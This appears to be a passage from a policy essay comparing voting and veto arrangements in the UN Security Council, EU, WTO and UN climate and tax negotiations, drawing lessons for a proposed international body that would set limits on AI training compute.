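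Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in August 2025, and a resolution to keep the sanctions suspended won only four votes. Western governments say the sanctions are in force again. Russia and China say the procedure was invalid and that the 2015 resolution expired in October 2025, and they have kept the sanctions committee from functioning. The snapback formally overcame the veto, but effective sanctions still required a chairman, experts and governments willing to enforce them.

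Article 51 of the Charter also allows states to use force in self-defence without the Council's permission. In 1946 the American delegation suggested that the atomic treaty define an "armed attack" broadly enough to include some preparations for one. The Charter's wording gives little support to that reading. A government that bombed a data centre merely because someone had trained a model there with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would find it very hard to justify the attack as self-defence.

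### A finding against a frontier state

Suppose inspectors in the thirty-state AI body report that a frontier state has secretly trained a model above the threshold, and twenty-four members vote to find it in breach. If the treaty then sends the case to the Security Council, the accused state can veto any penalty. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) concludes from the nuclear case that AI governance needs ways to stop powerful states from shielding themselves. This is hard to achieve because, as in 1946, those states would have to agree to such measures.

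The IAEA has never tested whether a great power would accept a finding against it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. The Security Council's five permanent members are the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, and they choose which of their civilian facilities to open to inspectors. Even in Iran, a middle-sized state protected by two great powers, a majority could not get inspectors into the bombed sites.

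An AI treaty would therefore need some other means of enforcement. The UN has no army. Under the Charter, states were supposed to sign agreements making forces available to the Council, but *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that no state has ever done so. Economic pressure is more plausible. The treaty could require members to stop supplying AI chips, chipmaking machines or cloud computing to a state found in breach, without a further vote. This would work only if those members controlled something the accused state needed and were willing to accept the losses from withholding it. The other frontier state would often control the most supplies, so a majority of smaller members might still need its help.

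Leaving enforcement outside the body might nevertheless make majority voting easier for a frontier state to accept. The state could let others vote on whether it had broken the rules while keeping a veto over penalties, much as the Soviet Union was prepared to allow majority decisions on inspection. Other governments would still learn from a finding that something was wrong, and could then decide whether to impose their own penalties.

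## Vetoes for vital national interests: the European Union

Unlike the UN Charter's veto, which belongs to five named states, a vital-interest veto belongs to every member. The written rule is majority voting, but a member can block a decision by declaring that an important national interest is at stake. This might suit an AI body whose members could accept losing most votes but not one on, say, a military model. The difficulty is settling who decides which interests are important enough. The European Union has the longest experience of this problem. Its members had an informal veto of this kind for about twenty years and then largely gave it up, though they keep a formal veto over most foreign policy.

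### The empty chair crisis

The European Economic Community, the EU's main predecessor, began work in 1958 with six members: France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Its founding treaty scheduled majority voting on subjects including grain prices and trade agreements to begin on 1 January 1966. From then on, a proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, would need 12 of the 17 votes in the Council, where the governments' ministers sat. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. France would therefore be unable to block a proposal alone or with only Luxembourg's support.

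French president Charles de Gaulle had come to power after France signed the treaty. Deschamps (1997) explains in *The 'empty chair' policy* that France regarded the change as an unacceptable loss of sovereignty. It also feared that a majority would undo the common farm policy, which it had struggled to persuade its partners to accept.

The crisis began over how to pay for that policy. In March 1965 the Commission, under its president Walter Hallstein, proposed a package that combined long-term farm funding, which France wanted, with two measures de Gaulle opposed, giving the Community its own revenue from import duties and giving the European Parliament power over spending. France wanted to settle only the farm funding by the 30 June deadline, but Italy, West Germany and the Netherlands insisted on discussing the whole package. The talks collapsed on the night of the deadline, and in early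 July France recalled its representatives and began to boycott the Council.

Historians disagree about how much the boycott had to do with voting. Van Middelaar (2008) writes in *Spanning the River* that de Gaulle's unspoken aim was to stop majority voting, and that the farm dispute gave him a pretext. The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, later said he had "burnt the bridges" with de Gaulle's approval. Ludlow (1999) argues in *Challenging French leadership in Europe* that the root cause was a clash over the Community's programme and who should lead it. Both accounts may be partly right, since a government that is losing control of an organisation's programme has more reason to fear being outvoted. Whatever the cause, by October Couve was saying that a deal on farm funding would no longer be enough and that France wanted a comprehensive revision of the treaty.

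The other five governments kept holding Council meetings without France but took no major decisions. They signed a secret declaration that the treaty would not change. De Gaulle came under pressure at home. Farmers, about a fifth of the electorate, feared for their subsidies, and the largest farmers' federation called for a vote against him in the December presidential election. He won only 44% in the first round. Before the second round, which he won, he let the five governments know that France would come to talks.

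### What the Luxembourg compromise settled

The EEC Council's *Final Communiqué of the extraordinary session of the Council* (1966) records the Luxembourg compromise, which the six governments reached on 29 January 1966. They agreed that if a majority decision would affect a member's "very important interests", they would try, within a reasonable time, to find a solution that everyone could adopt. France added that in such cases discussion had to continue until agreement was unanimous. All six noted that they disagreed about what should happen if they failed to reach agreement, but said that this need not stop the Community from resuming its work.

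The five never accepted that France had a veto, and the treaty still provided for majority voting. The compromise did not define a "very important" interest or a "reasonable time". Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, had proposed a limit of three rounds of negotiation, but Couve refused. The only firm promise on voting was that the six would decide a short list of pending farm matters by common consent, including farm funding and the prices of milk, beef and sugar. In 1974 a British minister told Parliament that the compromise was a "practical understanding" that did not formally modify the treaties (Hansard, 1974).

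In practice it gave every member a veto. When France first invoked an important interest to stop a vote, the other five members let it. Robert Marjolin, a French member of the Commission, wrote that the five could in theory have outvoted France and taken it to court for disobeying, but that this would have destroyed the Community. The five soon began using the veto themselves.

Governments formally invoked the compromise perhaps ten times in fifteen years, but it discouraged votes far more often than that. Van Middelaar cites an estimate that the Council voted only six to ten times between 1966 and 1974. One government's objection usually stopped discussion, even when nothing important was at stake, and hundreds of Commission proposals never reached a decision. *The legacy of the Luxembourg Compromise, 1966–1986*, from the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, notes that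 scholars count this veto culture among the causes of the Community's stagnation in the 1970s. Counting formal vetoes in an AI body would similarly understate the veto's effect, because a chair who expected a frontier state to object might never put a lower training threshold to a vote.

### How voting returned

Voting became more common in the late 1970s, but the Council did not override a declared national interest until May 1982. Britain had accepted much of that year's farm price package but was withholding final agreement to get a better deal on its contribution to the Community budget. The Belgian chairman called a vote anyway, and seven of the ten members approved the prices. Denmark and Greece joined Britain in protesting.

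Peter Walker, the British agriculture minister, told the House of Commons the next day that the majority had violated the established practice of the Community. He put the extra cost to Britain at about £120 million a year. But he conceded that the regulations were legally passed and would become law (Hansard, 1982). When a member of Parliament asked him to stop British payments to the Community until it reversed the decision, he refused to promise that.

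The French agriculture minister, Édith Cresson, said that her government had not abandoned the compromise, but that the compromise had never been meant to let one member paralyse the Community. In a House of Lords debate the following week, a speaker also questioned whether blocking farm prices to win concessions on the budget was a proper use of the veto (Hansard, 1982).

Walker pointed out that it would be hard to write a definition covering everything a government might consider a national interest, and that the Community had until then accepted each government's own view. The basic weakness of a vital-interest veto is that someone has to decide what is vital. If the objecting state decides, it can veto anything, but if the other members decide, as they did in 1982, the state may lose its protection when it most wants it. An AI treaty could name protected subjects in advance, such as military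 systems, but members would still argue about whether a general-purpose model was military.

Britain's acceptance of the result is evidence that an outvoted state will comply, though the stakes were modest. The dispute was about money, and Britain's partners were able to settle it in 1984 by agreeing to a lasting rebate on its budget contributions. A payment could not so easily compensate a state for losing its lead in AI.

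Van Middelaar gives several reasons why the veto weakened further. The Community had grown from six members to ten, with Spain and Portugal waiting to join, and getting everyone to agree was becoming impractical. The European Parliament, directly elected since 1979, pressed for majority voting. François Mitterrand was also the first French president since de Gaulle who did not depend on Gaullist support. In May 1984 he compared the Community to the old Polish parliament, where any member could block a decision, and called for a return to the treaties.

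The Single European Act, which took effect in July 1987, introduced majority voting for most of the laws needed to create a single market. The governments all wanted that market but could not complete it if each could block any of its laws. In the same month, the Council changed its rules of procedure so that its president had to call a vote if a majority of ministers asked for one. Until then, a cautious president could protect an objector by not calling a vote.

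Germany was probably the last state to use the Luxembourg veto successfully, over farm prices in 1985. British and French ministers continued to tell their parliaments that the veto existed. But when Britain opposed two proposed laws on working hours and parental leave in the early 1990s, it decided that invoking the veto might backfire and fought them in the Community's court instead.

Later treaties extended majority voting to many more subjects, and the Council of the EU's *Voting system* says the Council now uses it for about 80% of its legislative work. Ministers still prefer to agree. In 2008, for example, 128 of 147 Council decisions were unanimous. Unlike in the 1970s, however, a government that objects now bargains knowing that the others can outvote it, which gives it a reason to settle.

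### The present rule and the Ioannina delay

Since November 2014, a proposal from the Commission has needed the votes of at least 55% of member states (15 of the current 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. For most proposals that do not come from the Commission, the required share of states rises to 72%, or 20 of the 27. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014), researchers at the European Parliament, note that the earlier rules were reputed to protect small and medium-sized states better than the current rules, which give more weight to population.

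A blocking minority based on population needs at least four states representing more than 35% of the EU's people. France, Germany and Italy have about 47%, but they cannot stop a proposal that the other 24 governments support. They could block it if any fourth state, even Malta, joined them. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. If a global AI body copied the four-state minimum, the United States and China could not block a decision even by voting together, so neither would be likely to join.

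The EU also has a way to slow down a majority without giving the minority a veto. In 1994 Austria, Finland and Sweden were about to join, and the size of a blocking minority was due to rise from 23 votes to 27. Britain and Spain feared losing influence and threatened to hold up the enlargement. At Ioannina in Greece, the foreign ministers agreed that if opponents had between 23 and 26 votes, the Council would spend a reasonable time seeking broader agreement.

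The Lisbon Treaty of 2007 brought back a version of this mechanism. Since April 2017, according to CVCE, a research centre on European integration, opponents can use it if they have at least 55% of the population, or 55% of the number of states, needed for a blocking minority. The population threshold is just over 19% of the EU's people. The Council must then discuss the matter and try to meet the opponents' concerns. Under the decision that created the procedure, published on EUR-Lex, this must not override any binding time limits in EU law. If the talks fail, the majority can still vote.

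A right to delay decisions would be a smaller concession for an AI body to make than a veto. A state that objected to a lower training threshold would get time to seek compensation or a longer transition, and the others could still act. But the treaty should specify how long the delay may last, because in 1966 France interpreted "reasonable time" as ending only when everyone agreed.

### Moving from unanimity to majority voting

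Some subjects, including taxation and most foreign policy, still require unanimity. The leaders of the member states, meeting as the European Council, could unanimously agree to change this through the bridging clauses that the German constitutional court considered in the Lisbon case. The leaders can move a single case or a whole area to qualified majority voting (Grahn 2009).

The general clause does not apply to decisions with military or defence implications, a limit that matters for AI. A separate clause for foreign policy has the same exception. By the end of 2025 the leaders had never used the general clause. Unanimity is hard to abolish even when most members are tired of it, because doing so requires unanimous consent and a government that values its veto can block the change.

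### The asylum vote of 2015

The EU's majority rule faced a hard test in September 2015, when large numbers of refugees were arriving in Italy and Greece. Governments had just agreed by consensus to relocate 40,000 asylum seekers to other member states. On 22 September the Council decided by majority vote to relocate another 120,000, assigning each participating state a share. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against, and Finland abstained.

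Slovakia and Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision. They argued, among other things, that the EU's leaders had said in June that governments would agree on the distribution by consensus. The Court rejected the challenge in September 2017, holding that a political statement by the leaders could not change the voting rule in the treaty. By that reasoning, the Luxembourg compromise could not have taken away the Council's legal right to vote either.

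Member states relocated about 34,700 people under the two decisions, or 22% of the 160,000 originally planned. Defiance explains only part of the shortfall. Governments later set aside 54,000 of the places for Syrians admitted from Turkey and never allocated others, which left a legal commitment of about 98,000. The scheme also covered only nationalities whose asylum claims usually succeeded, and in practice it excluded most people who reached Greece after the EU's March 2016 migration deal with Turkey.

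How a government voted was a poor guide to what it did afterwards:

| State | Vote in September 2015 | People it took in |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Against | 0 |
| Czech Republic | Against | 12 |
| Slovakia | Against | 16 |
| Romania | Against | 728 |
| Finland | Abstained | Almost 2,000 |
| Poland | For | 0 |

Poland voted in favour, but a month later it elected a new government, which refused to carry out the decision. Romania lost the vote but still took in several hundred people, well short of its share. Compliance therefore depended heavily on domestic politics, which can also change after a unanimous decision.

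The Commission took Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to court, and in April 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that all three had broken EU law. The governments had argued that they were protecting public order and internal security. The Court held that a state could refuse a particular person on those grounds but could not use them to suspend the whole scheme. The ruling came more than two years after the relocation period had ended, and none of the three paid a fine. A similar delay would make a judgment on an AI limit nearly useless, because by then the offending state could have trained the model, used it and built its successor.

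The dispute made governments much more reluctant to vote on asylum. In 2016 the Commission proposed a permanent system for sharing out asylum seekers. A majority could have adopted it over objections, but the Council never put it to a decisive vote, and the Commission withdrew it in 2020. In June 2023 the Council again used a majority vote to settle its position on a new asylum system. Poland and Hungary retaliated by blocking a joint statement on migration at a summit later that month.

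The Council adopted the new laws in May 2024, with Poland and Hungary opposed. The laws require every state to help the states under the most pressure, but let each choose between accepting people, paying money and providing other support. The majority kept its right to decide but stopped insisting that every state accept people, the obligation that had caused most of the trouble. A limit on AI training leaves less room for this kind of choice, because a state that pays a fee and trains the prohibited model anyway has not reduced the danger.

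### Foreign policy and the Russian assets

Every EU member can still block most foreign policy decisions. The Council may use a qualified majority to carry out some policies that the leaders have already agreed, but a government can stop the vote by citing "vital and stated reasons of national policy". The Council can then refer the matter to the leaders, who must decide unanimously. Van Middelaar calls this emergency brake the first successor in treaty law to the Luxembourg compromise. France failed to write such a veto into the treaty in 1966, and the treaty now includes it only for foreign policy.

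After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary used its veto more aggressively than any other EU government. It held up military aid, sanctions and steps towards Ukraine's membership of the EU. At a summit in December 2023, Orbán left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine, but he blocked a €50 billion aid package until February 2024. The day before the December summit, the Commission had released about €10 billion of EU funds that it had been withholding from Hungary, saying that Hungary had met the conditions on judicial reform. Critics saw the release as payment for Orbán's cooperation, the kind of gain that Buchanan and Tullock expected stubborn members to make under unanimity.

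Other governments looked for legal ways around Orbán. The EU had frozen about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets, but all its members had to agree to renew the freeze every six months, so Hungary could have released the money by refusing to renew it once. On 12 December 2025 the Council instead prohibited the return of the assets for as long as the economic threat lasted. It used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against, and Orbán called the move unlawful.

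The majority argued that returning the money to Russia during the war would endanger the EU's economy. That is plausible, but the assets were frozen as part of a foreign policy on which Hungary had a veto. A state joining an AI body should expect similar arguments. If the treaty requires unanimity on security but only a majority on safety standards, members who want a training limit will try to describe it as a safety standard rather than a security measure.

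A week later the leaders chose not to outvote Belgium over a loan to Ukraine. The Commission wanted to fund the loan with the frozen assets, and had proposed a legal route that allowed a majority vote. Belgium, where a financial company held most of the assets, feared it would have to bear the losses if Russia sued. The leaders instead agreed to borrow €90 billion on the EU's behalf and exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the costs. The majority had been willing to outvote two states that disagreed with its policy, but not the one that would carry most of the risk. In an AI body, a frontier state would likewise carry most of the risk.

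Some member states and the European Parliament have tried to reduce the veto. In May 2023 nine governments, including those of France, Germany and Italy, formed a group to promote majority voting in foreign policy. That November the Parliament voted 291 to 274 to propose treaty changes that would replace unanimity in many areas. Every member state must ratify such changes, and none of the changes had taken effect by late 2026. Smaller states have reason to be wary, because a veto gives them influence they would otherwise lack over large neighbours.

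### What an AI body would lack

The EU's record is the best evidence that states will accept binding majority votes on important matters, but the EU has unusual means of holding its members together.

The EU's court system is probably the hardest of these to reproduce. An AI treaty could create a tribunal, but the Court of Justice also relies on national courts, which apply EU law in ordinary cases, even against their own governments. American courts would not enforce an AI body's decisions unless Congress gave those decisions legal force, as the methyl bromide case showed, and a ruling against China would take effect only if the Chinese government chose to obey it.

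The EU can also withhold money. In June 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for failing to comply with an earlier judgment on its treatment of asylum seekers. Hungary refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the fines from its EU funds. An AI body would probably have a small budget, and the frontier states would pay into it. It could distribute chips or access to models, but those would come mainly from the same two states.

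Trade gives an EU member another reason to stay, because it could lose easy access to its main market if it left. The United States and China trade heavily with each other and with other countries, but they would not need an AI body to do so. The body's members could make access to chips conditional on accepting its decisions, but this would put more pressure on a state that imports chips than on one that controls their supply.

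The EU also votes on a wider range of subjects than an AI body would. An EU government that loses on farm prices may win next month on transport, and can trade its vote on one for support on the other. An AI body would repeatedly vote on closely related limits, and the same one or two states would bear most of the burden each time. Adding benefits such as shared research or access to models would give members more to trade, but a frontier state would still give more than it received on most of them.

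France's return in 1966 shows how much these ties can matter. De Gaulle could defy five governments, but French farmers wanted the Community's money and said so at an election. A treaty that only restricts AI would create no such group in the United States or China. Companies there might well welcome a boycott by their government, since it would free them from the treaty's limits. Citizens afraid of AI might press their government to return, but they would gain a lower risk of disaster, which is harder to notice than a farm subsidy.

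Even with all these advantages, EU governments took about twenty years to start voting regularly on the subjects their treaty had already opened to majority decisions, and they have kept unanimity for most decisions on security. An AI body would begin with security questions, the kind on which EU governments have given up the veto least.

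## Consensus, and how one state can block it

Ministers in the EU's Council usually try to agree even when they could vote. Many global bodies go further and decide almost everything by consensus. One formal objection there stops a text, so every member has a veto on paper, though using it can be much harder for some states than for others.

### Silence, pressure and the chair

Under consensus, the chair asks whether anyone objects instead of counting supporters. If nobody objects, the chair declares the text adopted. A government that dislikes the text can stay silent and explain its reservations afterwards.

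India was ready to do something like this at COP31, the UN climate conference held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *No deal* reports that India, speaking for a bloc of developing countries, criticised parts of the final draft but said the group was prepared to move forward. Silence of this kind helps a text pass, but it is weak evidence of what a government will do later. A consensus to lower an AI threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP could include several states that have no plans to enforce it.

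An objector has to object openly, often late at night, after other delegations have already made concessions. Ministers from those countries may call the objector's government. A small country that depends on foreign aid will find this pressure harder to resist than a great power. Consensus therefore works somewhat like weighted voting, though no treaty sets the weights. A frontier state might well prefer consensus to an explicit veto, since it gets nearly the same protection without asking for a privilege.

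The chair also has some power, because the chair decides when the discussion is over and whether a raised flag counts as an objection. At the 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil, the president gavelled through a decision on adapting to climate change while Panama, Uruguay and others were signalling points of order. He suspended the meeting for more than an hour, then said he regretted not knowing about the signals. The decision stood, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) recounts.

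States may prefer consensus even where they could legally vote. A government in the majority today may be in the minority next year, and it may need the losing side's cooperation to make the decision work. Indu Murthy, a scientist at an Indian policy institute, made the second point after the Antalya summit, arguing in National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making* that a majority could pass decisions but could not make countries cut emissions, and that countries that kept losing might walk away. Critics of consensus usually reply that it keeps countries involved by weakening the text until it requires very little of them.

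### How the United States stopped the WTO's appeals

The WTO has more than 160 members and a system for judging disputes between them. A panel of experts hears each complaint. Until 2019 the losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven seats and needed three members to hear a case.

A state cannot veto a WTO case against itself. Members adopt a panel's report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, a rule trade lawyers call negative consensus. A similar rule covers the creation of panels. The United States objected in November 2026 when Brazil asked for a panel on American import duties, but under WTO rules an objection only delays the panel until the complainant asks again.

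Appointments to the Appellate Body, however, need ordinary consensus. The Obama administration blocked one member's reappointment in 2016, and the first Trump administration refused all new appointments from 2017. Two of the last three members left when their terms expired on 10 December 2019, and the one who remained could not hear appeals alone. The European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) dates the loss of a guaranteed, binding appeal to the following day.

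The United States complains that the Appellate Body invented obligations that members had never accepted. The US trade representative's office argued in *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that limits on the dispute system protect American sovereignty by keeping out "rules that the U.S. Congress has not approved". The American court in the methyl bromide case had much the same worry. Other governments offered reforms in 2019 that addressed part of the complaint, but the United States rejected them.

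The United States has kept blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body through three changes of president. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies. The United States again refused, as the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records. The United States had already listed 56 examples of the body exceeding its powers, and it would not accept the body operating during reform talks.

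A government that loses before a WTO panel can now block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The WTO cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal ends, and without members the body cannot hear it. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, describes such a case as going "into the void" in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). The United States made such an appeal in February 2026, after a panel ruling on its clean energy tax credits, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026).

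The WTO's founders removed the veto over rulings but kept it over appointments, which was enough to disable the system. The same could happen to an AI body. If two thirds of its members could lower the training threshold but choosing the chief inspector required consensus, a frontier state could lose the vote on the threshold and still prevent anyone from checking compliance by blocking the appointment.

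### Why 132 members have not outvoted one

Under Article IX of the agreement that created the WTO, members are to decide by voting if they cannot reach consensus. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need only a majority of the votes cast. The 132 members behind Colombia's proposal are more than three quarters of the membership, so they have enough votes to pass it.

It is less clear that WTO members have the legal right to fill the appeals court's seats by vote. Appointments belong to the Dispute Settlement Body, where every member sits and which decides by consensus under the dispute rules. A footnote to Article IX preserves this exception to majority voting. Some trade lawyers have argued that the General Council, the WTO's main standing body, could vote to fill the seats in an emergency, because under the same rules members "shall" fill vacancies as they arise. The United States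 would dispute this, and there is no working appeals court to settle the argument.

Politics probably matters more than the footnote. The United States could leave the WTO, or ignore judges appointed over its objection. The 132 also have reason to fear the precedent, because a government that votes down the United States on appointments may later be outvoted on farm subsidies. India, for example, has used the consensus rule to keep an investment agreement that most members supported out of the WTO's rules.

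WTO members ratified a clause providing for decisions by majority vote, but they have hardly ever allowed a vote since the organisation opened in 1995.

### An appeals court for those who want one

In 2020 a group including the European Union, China and Brazil created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) as a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body. It relies on an existing WTO clause that lets members send a dispute to arbitration. Participants promise not to appeal disputes with one another to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases, and to accept the arbitrators' ruling. By March 2026 the MPIA covered 61 WTO members and had resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*.

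There have been only two appeals in six years, though Okonjo-Iweala argues that the promise itself matters more than the number of cases. In the second appeal, decided in 2025, arbitrators ruled partly against China in a case the European Union had brought over Chinese court orders in patent disputes. China, one of the two frontier states, has therefore agreed to binding rulings that it cannot veto. But those rulings come from arbitrators applying existing rules, and China, as a huge exporter, gains from a system that also binds the countries that buy its goods.

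The arrangement restores appeals only among its participants, and the United States, which caused the problem, has not joined. A country that challenges American tariffs can therefore win before a panel and still get no binding result if the United States appeals.

WTO members still bring disputes, however. In the two years before March 2026, they brought 22 new cases, adopted panel reports in five disputes without an appeal and settled eight others. Governments that expect to keep trading with each other have reasons to comply with rulings even when they could avoid them, and an AI treaty might not give them such reasons.

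### The climate convention's missing voting rule

The WTO has a voting rule that its members don't use, but the 198 parties to the 1992 UN climate convention have never adopted one. Rule 42 of the convention's draft rules of procedure would have let a two-thirds majority decide as a last resort. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies objected to it in the early 1990s (Grist, *One rule is dooming the UN climate talks*, 2025), and the parties have applied all the draft rules except rule 42 ever since. Adopting it would require consensus, so states that expect to lose votes can block it.

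In 2025, Brazil proposed keeping the question on future agendas but suspending discussion of it. The Arab Group was open to that, but the European Union wanted to keep talking, and the consultations ended without agreement, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 20 November 2025* (2025). Adoption of the rules was on the agenda again at COP31.

Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the Antalya negotiations, complained that "you also need consensus to change consensus". That is true in practice, although Article 15 of the convention lets three quarters of the parties present and voting adopt an amendment once efforts at consensus have failed. Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed in 2011 to write majority voting into the convention this way. But an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it, so if Saudi Arabia declined, some parties would be subject to votes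 and others would not.

### Bolivia at Cancún

The 2009 UN climate conference in Copenhagen failed to adopt its main agreement after a handful of states objected. A year later in Cancún, only Bolivia objected, and the chair declared the agreement adopted without a vote. Bolivia's ambassador, Pablo Solón, had argued that the deal was far too weak to prevent dangerous warming and that there was no consensus without Bolivia. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister who was presiding, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity and that one delegation could not veto what all the others wanted. She said the record would note Bolivia's objection, and brought down the gavel to applause.

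Bolivia was right by the usual definition of consensus, because it was present and formally objected. It threatened to go to the International Court of Justice, but no ruling followed, and the Cancún agreements went into effect. They set up a climate fund and recorded national pledges, which other countries could carry out without Bolivia's help.

Chairs have been much more careful with the United States. In more than a hundred attempts to fill the WTO's Appellate Body, no chair has declared consensus over the US objection. A chair can override an objector, as happened with Bolivia, only when the objector is weak and dispensable, and a frontier state in an AI body would be neither.

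A larger state can also retaliate. At the Doha conference in 2012, the chair gavelled through decisions while Russia, supported by Belarus and Ukraine, was trying to object. The following summer the three countries blocked the agenda of one of the convention's permanent committees, which lost its whole two-week session. They also asked for a formal discussion of how the convention makes decisions, including the power of presiding officers. Russia was still pressing for that discussion in Belém in 2025, though Ukraine had by then withdrawn its support.

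### Panama's proposal and the collapse at Antalya

In October 2025 Panama's environment minister, Juan Carlos Navarro, said that getting nearly 200 countries to agree by consensus was almost impossible. He wanted the UN climate conference to decide by simple majority, as the General Assembly does, according to La Nación's *Panamá pedirá que la COP30 adopte acuerdos por mayoría*. Greenpeace also called for majority voting, and Christiana Figueres, an architect of the 2015 Paris Agreement, had made a similar suggestion. The conference, held in Belém, did not change how it makes decisions.

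Navarro tried again in an open letter dated 19 November 2026, during the Antalya talks. He asked for simple-majority decisions whenever consensus proved impossible, so that a few states could not block the rest. La Nación's *Panamá amenaza con bloqueo en la COP31* reports that he also promised to object to any decision that left the existing rules unreformed. Under consensus, Panama's objection would block the decision. Russia, Argentina and African states wanted to keep reform of the process out of the main text, according to The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Faces a Divided Draft*.

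Three days later the talks collapsed when the European Union, Britain, Norway, Panama and several island states rejected the final text because it did not mention fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to a separate decision on cutting emissions, which also failed, as Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reports.

More than 130 countries had wanted the main text to restate the commitment to move away from fossil fuels. They were a clear majority of the 198 parties, so Panama's rule would probably have let them insert the words. The old two-thirds draft would have required 132 votes if every party voted, so the result would have been close. Majority voting could also have worked against Panama. Some governments that preferred stronger language might have voted for the weak text to avoid leaving without an agreement, and the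 objectors could not then have stopped it.

After the COP31 talks in Antalya collapsed, Al Gore called for significant reform. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, defended consensus by pointing to the Paris Agreement but admitted that it had fallen short in Antalya. On 3 December he announced changes to how his office supports the talks, with closer advice to host governments and more diplomacy between conferences. The changes did not end decision-making by consensus, according to The Asian Age's *UN Climate Body Unveils Reforms After COP31 Talks Collapse*.

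Some governments are moving parts of the climate work elsewhere. About 90 countries, including Britain, Mexico and Nigeria, were expected to send representatives to a 2027 conference on leaving fossil fuels (*Can climate diplomacy build on collapse of COP31?*, The Korea Times, 2026). Neither a new forum nor a new voting rule would cover the United States, which Donald Trump had already withdrawn from the UN climate process.

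### The Arms Trade Treaty

Supporters of a treaty can get past an objector quickly by moving the text to a forum that decides by majority vote. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, was negotiated for years under consensus, which the United States had made a condition of its support. On 28 March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. Its supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April, five days after the objection, by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

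The treaty came into force in December 2014. Its parties held their first conference in Mexico the following August and agreed to decide by majority vote instead of consensus. Common Dreams, an American news site, reported that campaigners hoped to keep powerful countries from using vetoes as they do in the Security Council. Only 72 countries had ratified the treaty by then, and the states most likely to want a veto were mostly absent.

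The General Assembly's vote opened the treaty for signature but did not bind any state. The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it, and in 2019 it told the UN that it did not intend to. Russia abstained and never signed. Their absence is a serious gap in a treaty about arms exports, and it matters much more than that of the three states that had blocked the text.

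China is the encouraging exception. It abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, after the majority rule was in place, so a great power may later join a treaty it did not support at first. But China may have welcomed the contrast with the United States. The treaty also leaves each government to judge its own arms exports, so joining did not give other states a vote on particular Chinese sales.

### The vote on voting in the UN tax talks

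Developing countries have used the same method on tax. Rich countries had long settled most international tax rules in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which works by consensus. The General Assembly voted to start negotiations, open to every member state, on a UN tax convention. The negotiations cover how countries tax multinational companies and very rich people, among other matters.

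The American delegation walked out on the first day of the organisational session in February 2025 and urged others to follow, but none did. The committee then spent much of the week arguing about its decision rule. Many states, including the African Group, preferred simple majority voting, while the European Union stressed consensus. The chair proposed a compromise for the convention's protocols, which are separate agreements on particular subjects. Delegates would first exhaust every effort to reach consensus, and could then decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority.

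Czechia, France, Italy, Malta and Britain proposed requiring consensus instead. They lost by 98 votes to 42, with 10 abstentions, and the committee adopted the chair's text (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 6 February 2025*, 2025). The winning side had 70% of the votes cast for or against, enough to win even under a two-thirds rule. Many states on the losing side warned that tax rules would fragment if proposals lacked enough support.

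A year later, every UN member except the United States was still taking part, according to the campaign group Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*. Several large, rich countries had lost a vote on the voting rule and carried on negotiating, which is better evidence that states will accept majority voting than votes on advice are. But these countries have given up little so far, because they can still try to weaken the text and then refuse to ratify it.

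By September 2026 the negotiators had formal drafts of the convention and two protocols, all binding, and aimed to finish in 2027. Pinner (2026) reports in *Africa Wants Majority Voting For Future UN Tax Pact Decisions* that the African Group also wants simple-majority voting among the governments that eventually ratify. This would be a much harder test of whether states accept majority voting, because majorities could then decide matters under a treaty already in force.

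Tove Maria Ryding of Eurodad welcomes the American absence. She argues that American companies will have to follow other countries' tax rules if they want to do business there. She has a point, since a government can tax sales on its own territory without American consent. But the United States can still exert pressure from outside. IPS Journal's *It's time to settle up* notes that the Trump administration secured an exemption for major American technology firms from the 15% global minimum tax. A UN tax treaty could face similar pressure.

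### A treaty without the objector

If the objector in the thirty-state AI body keeps using consensus to block a lower threshold, the other members could write a new treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and have the General Assembly adopt it by a large majority. The objector could not prevent this, but it would not have to join the treaty.

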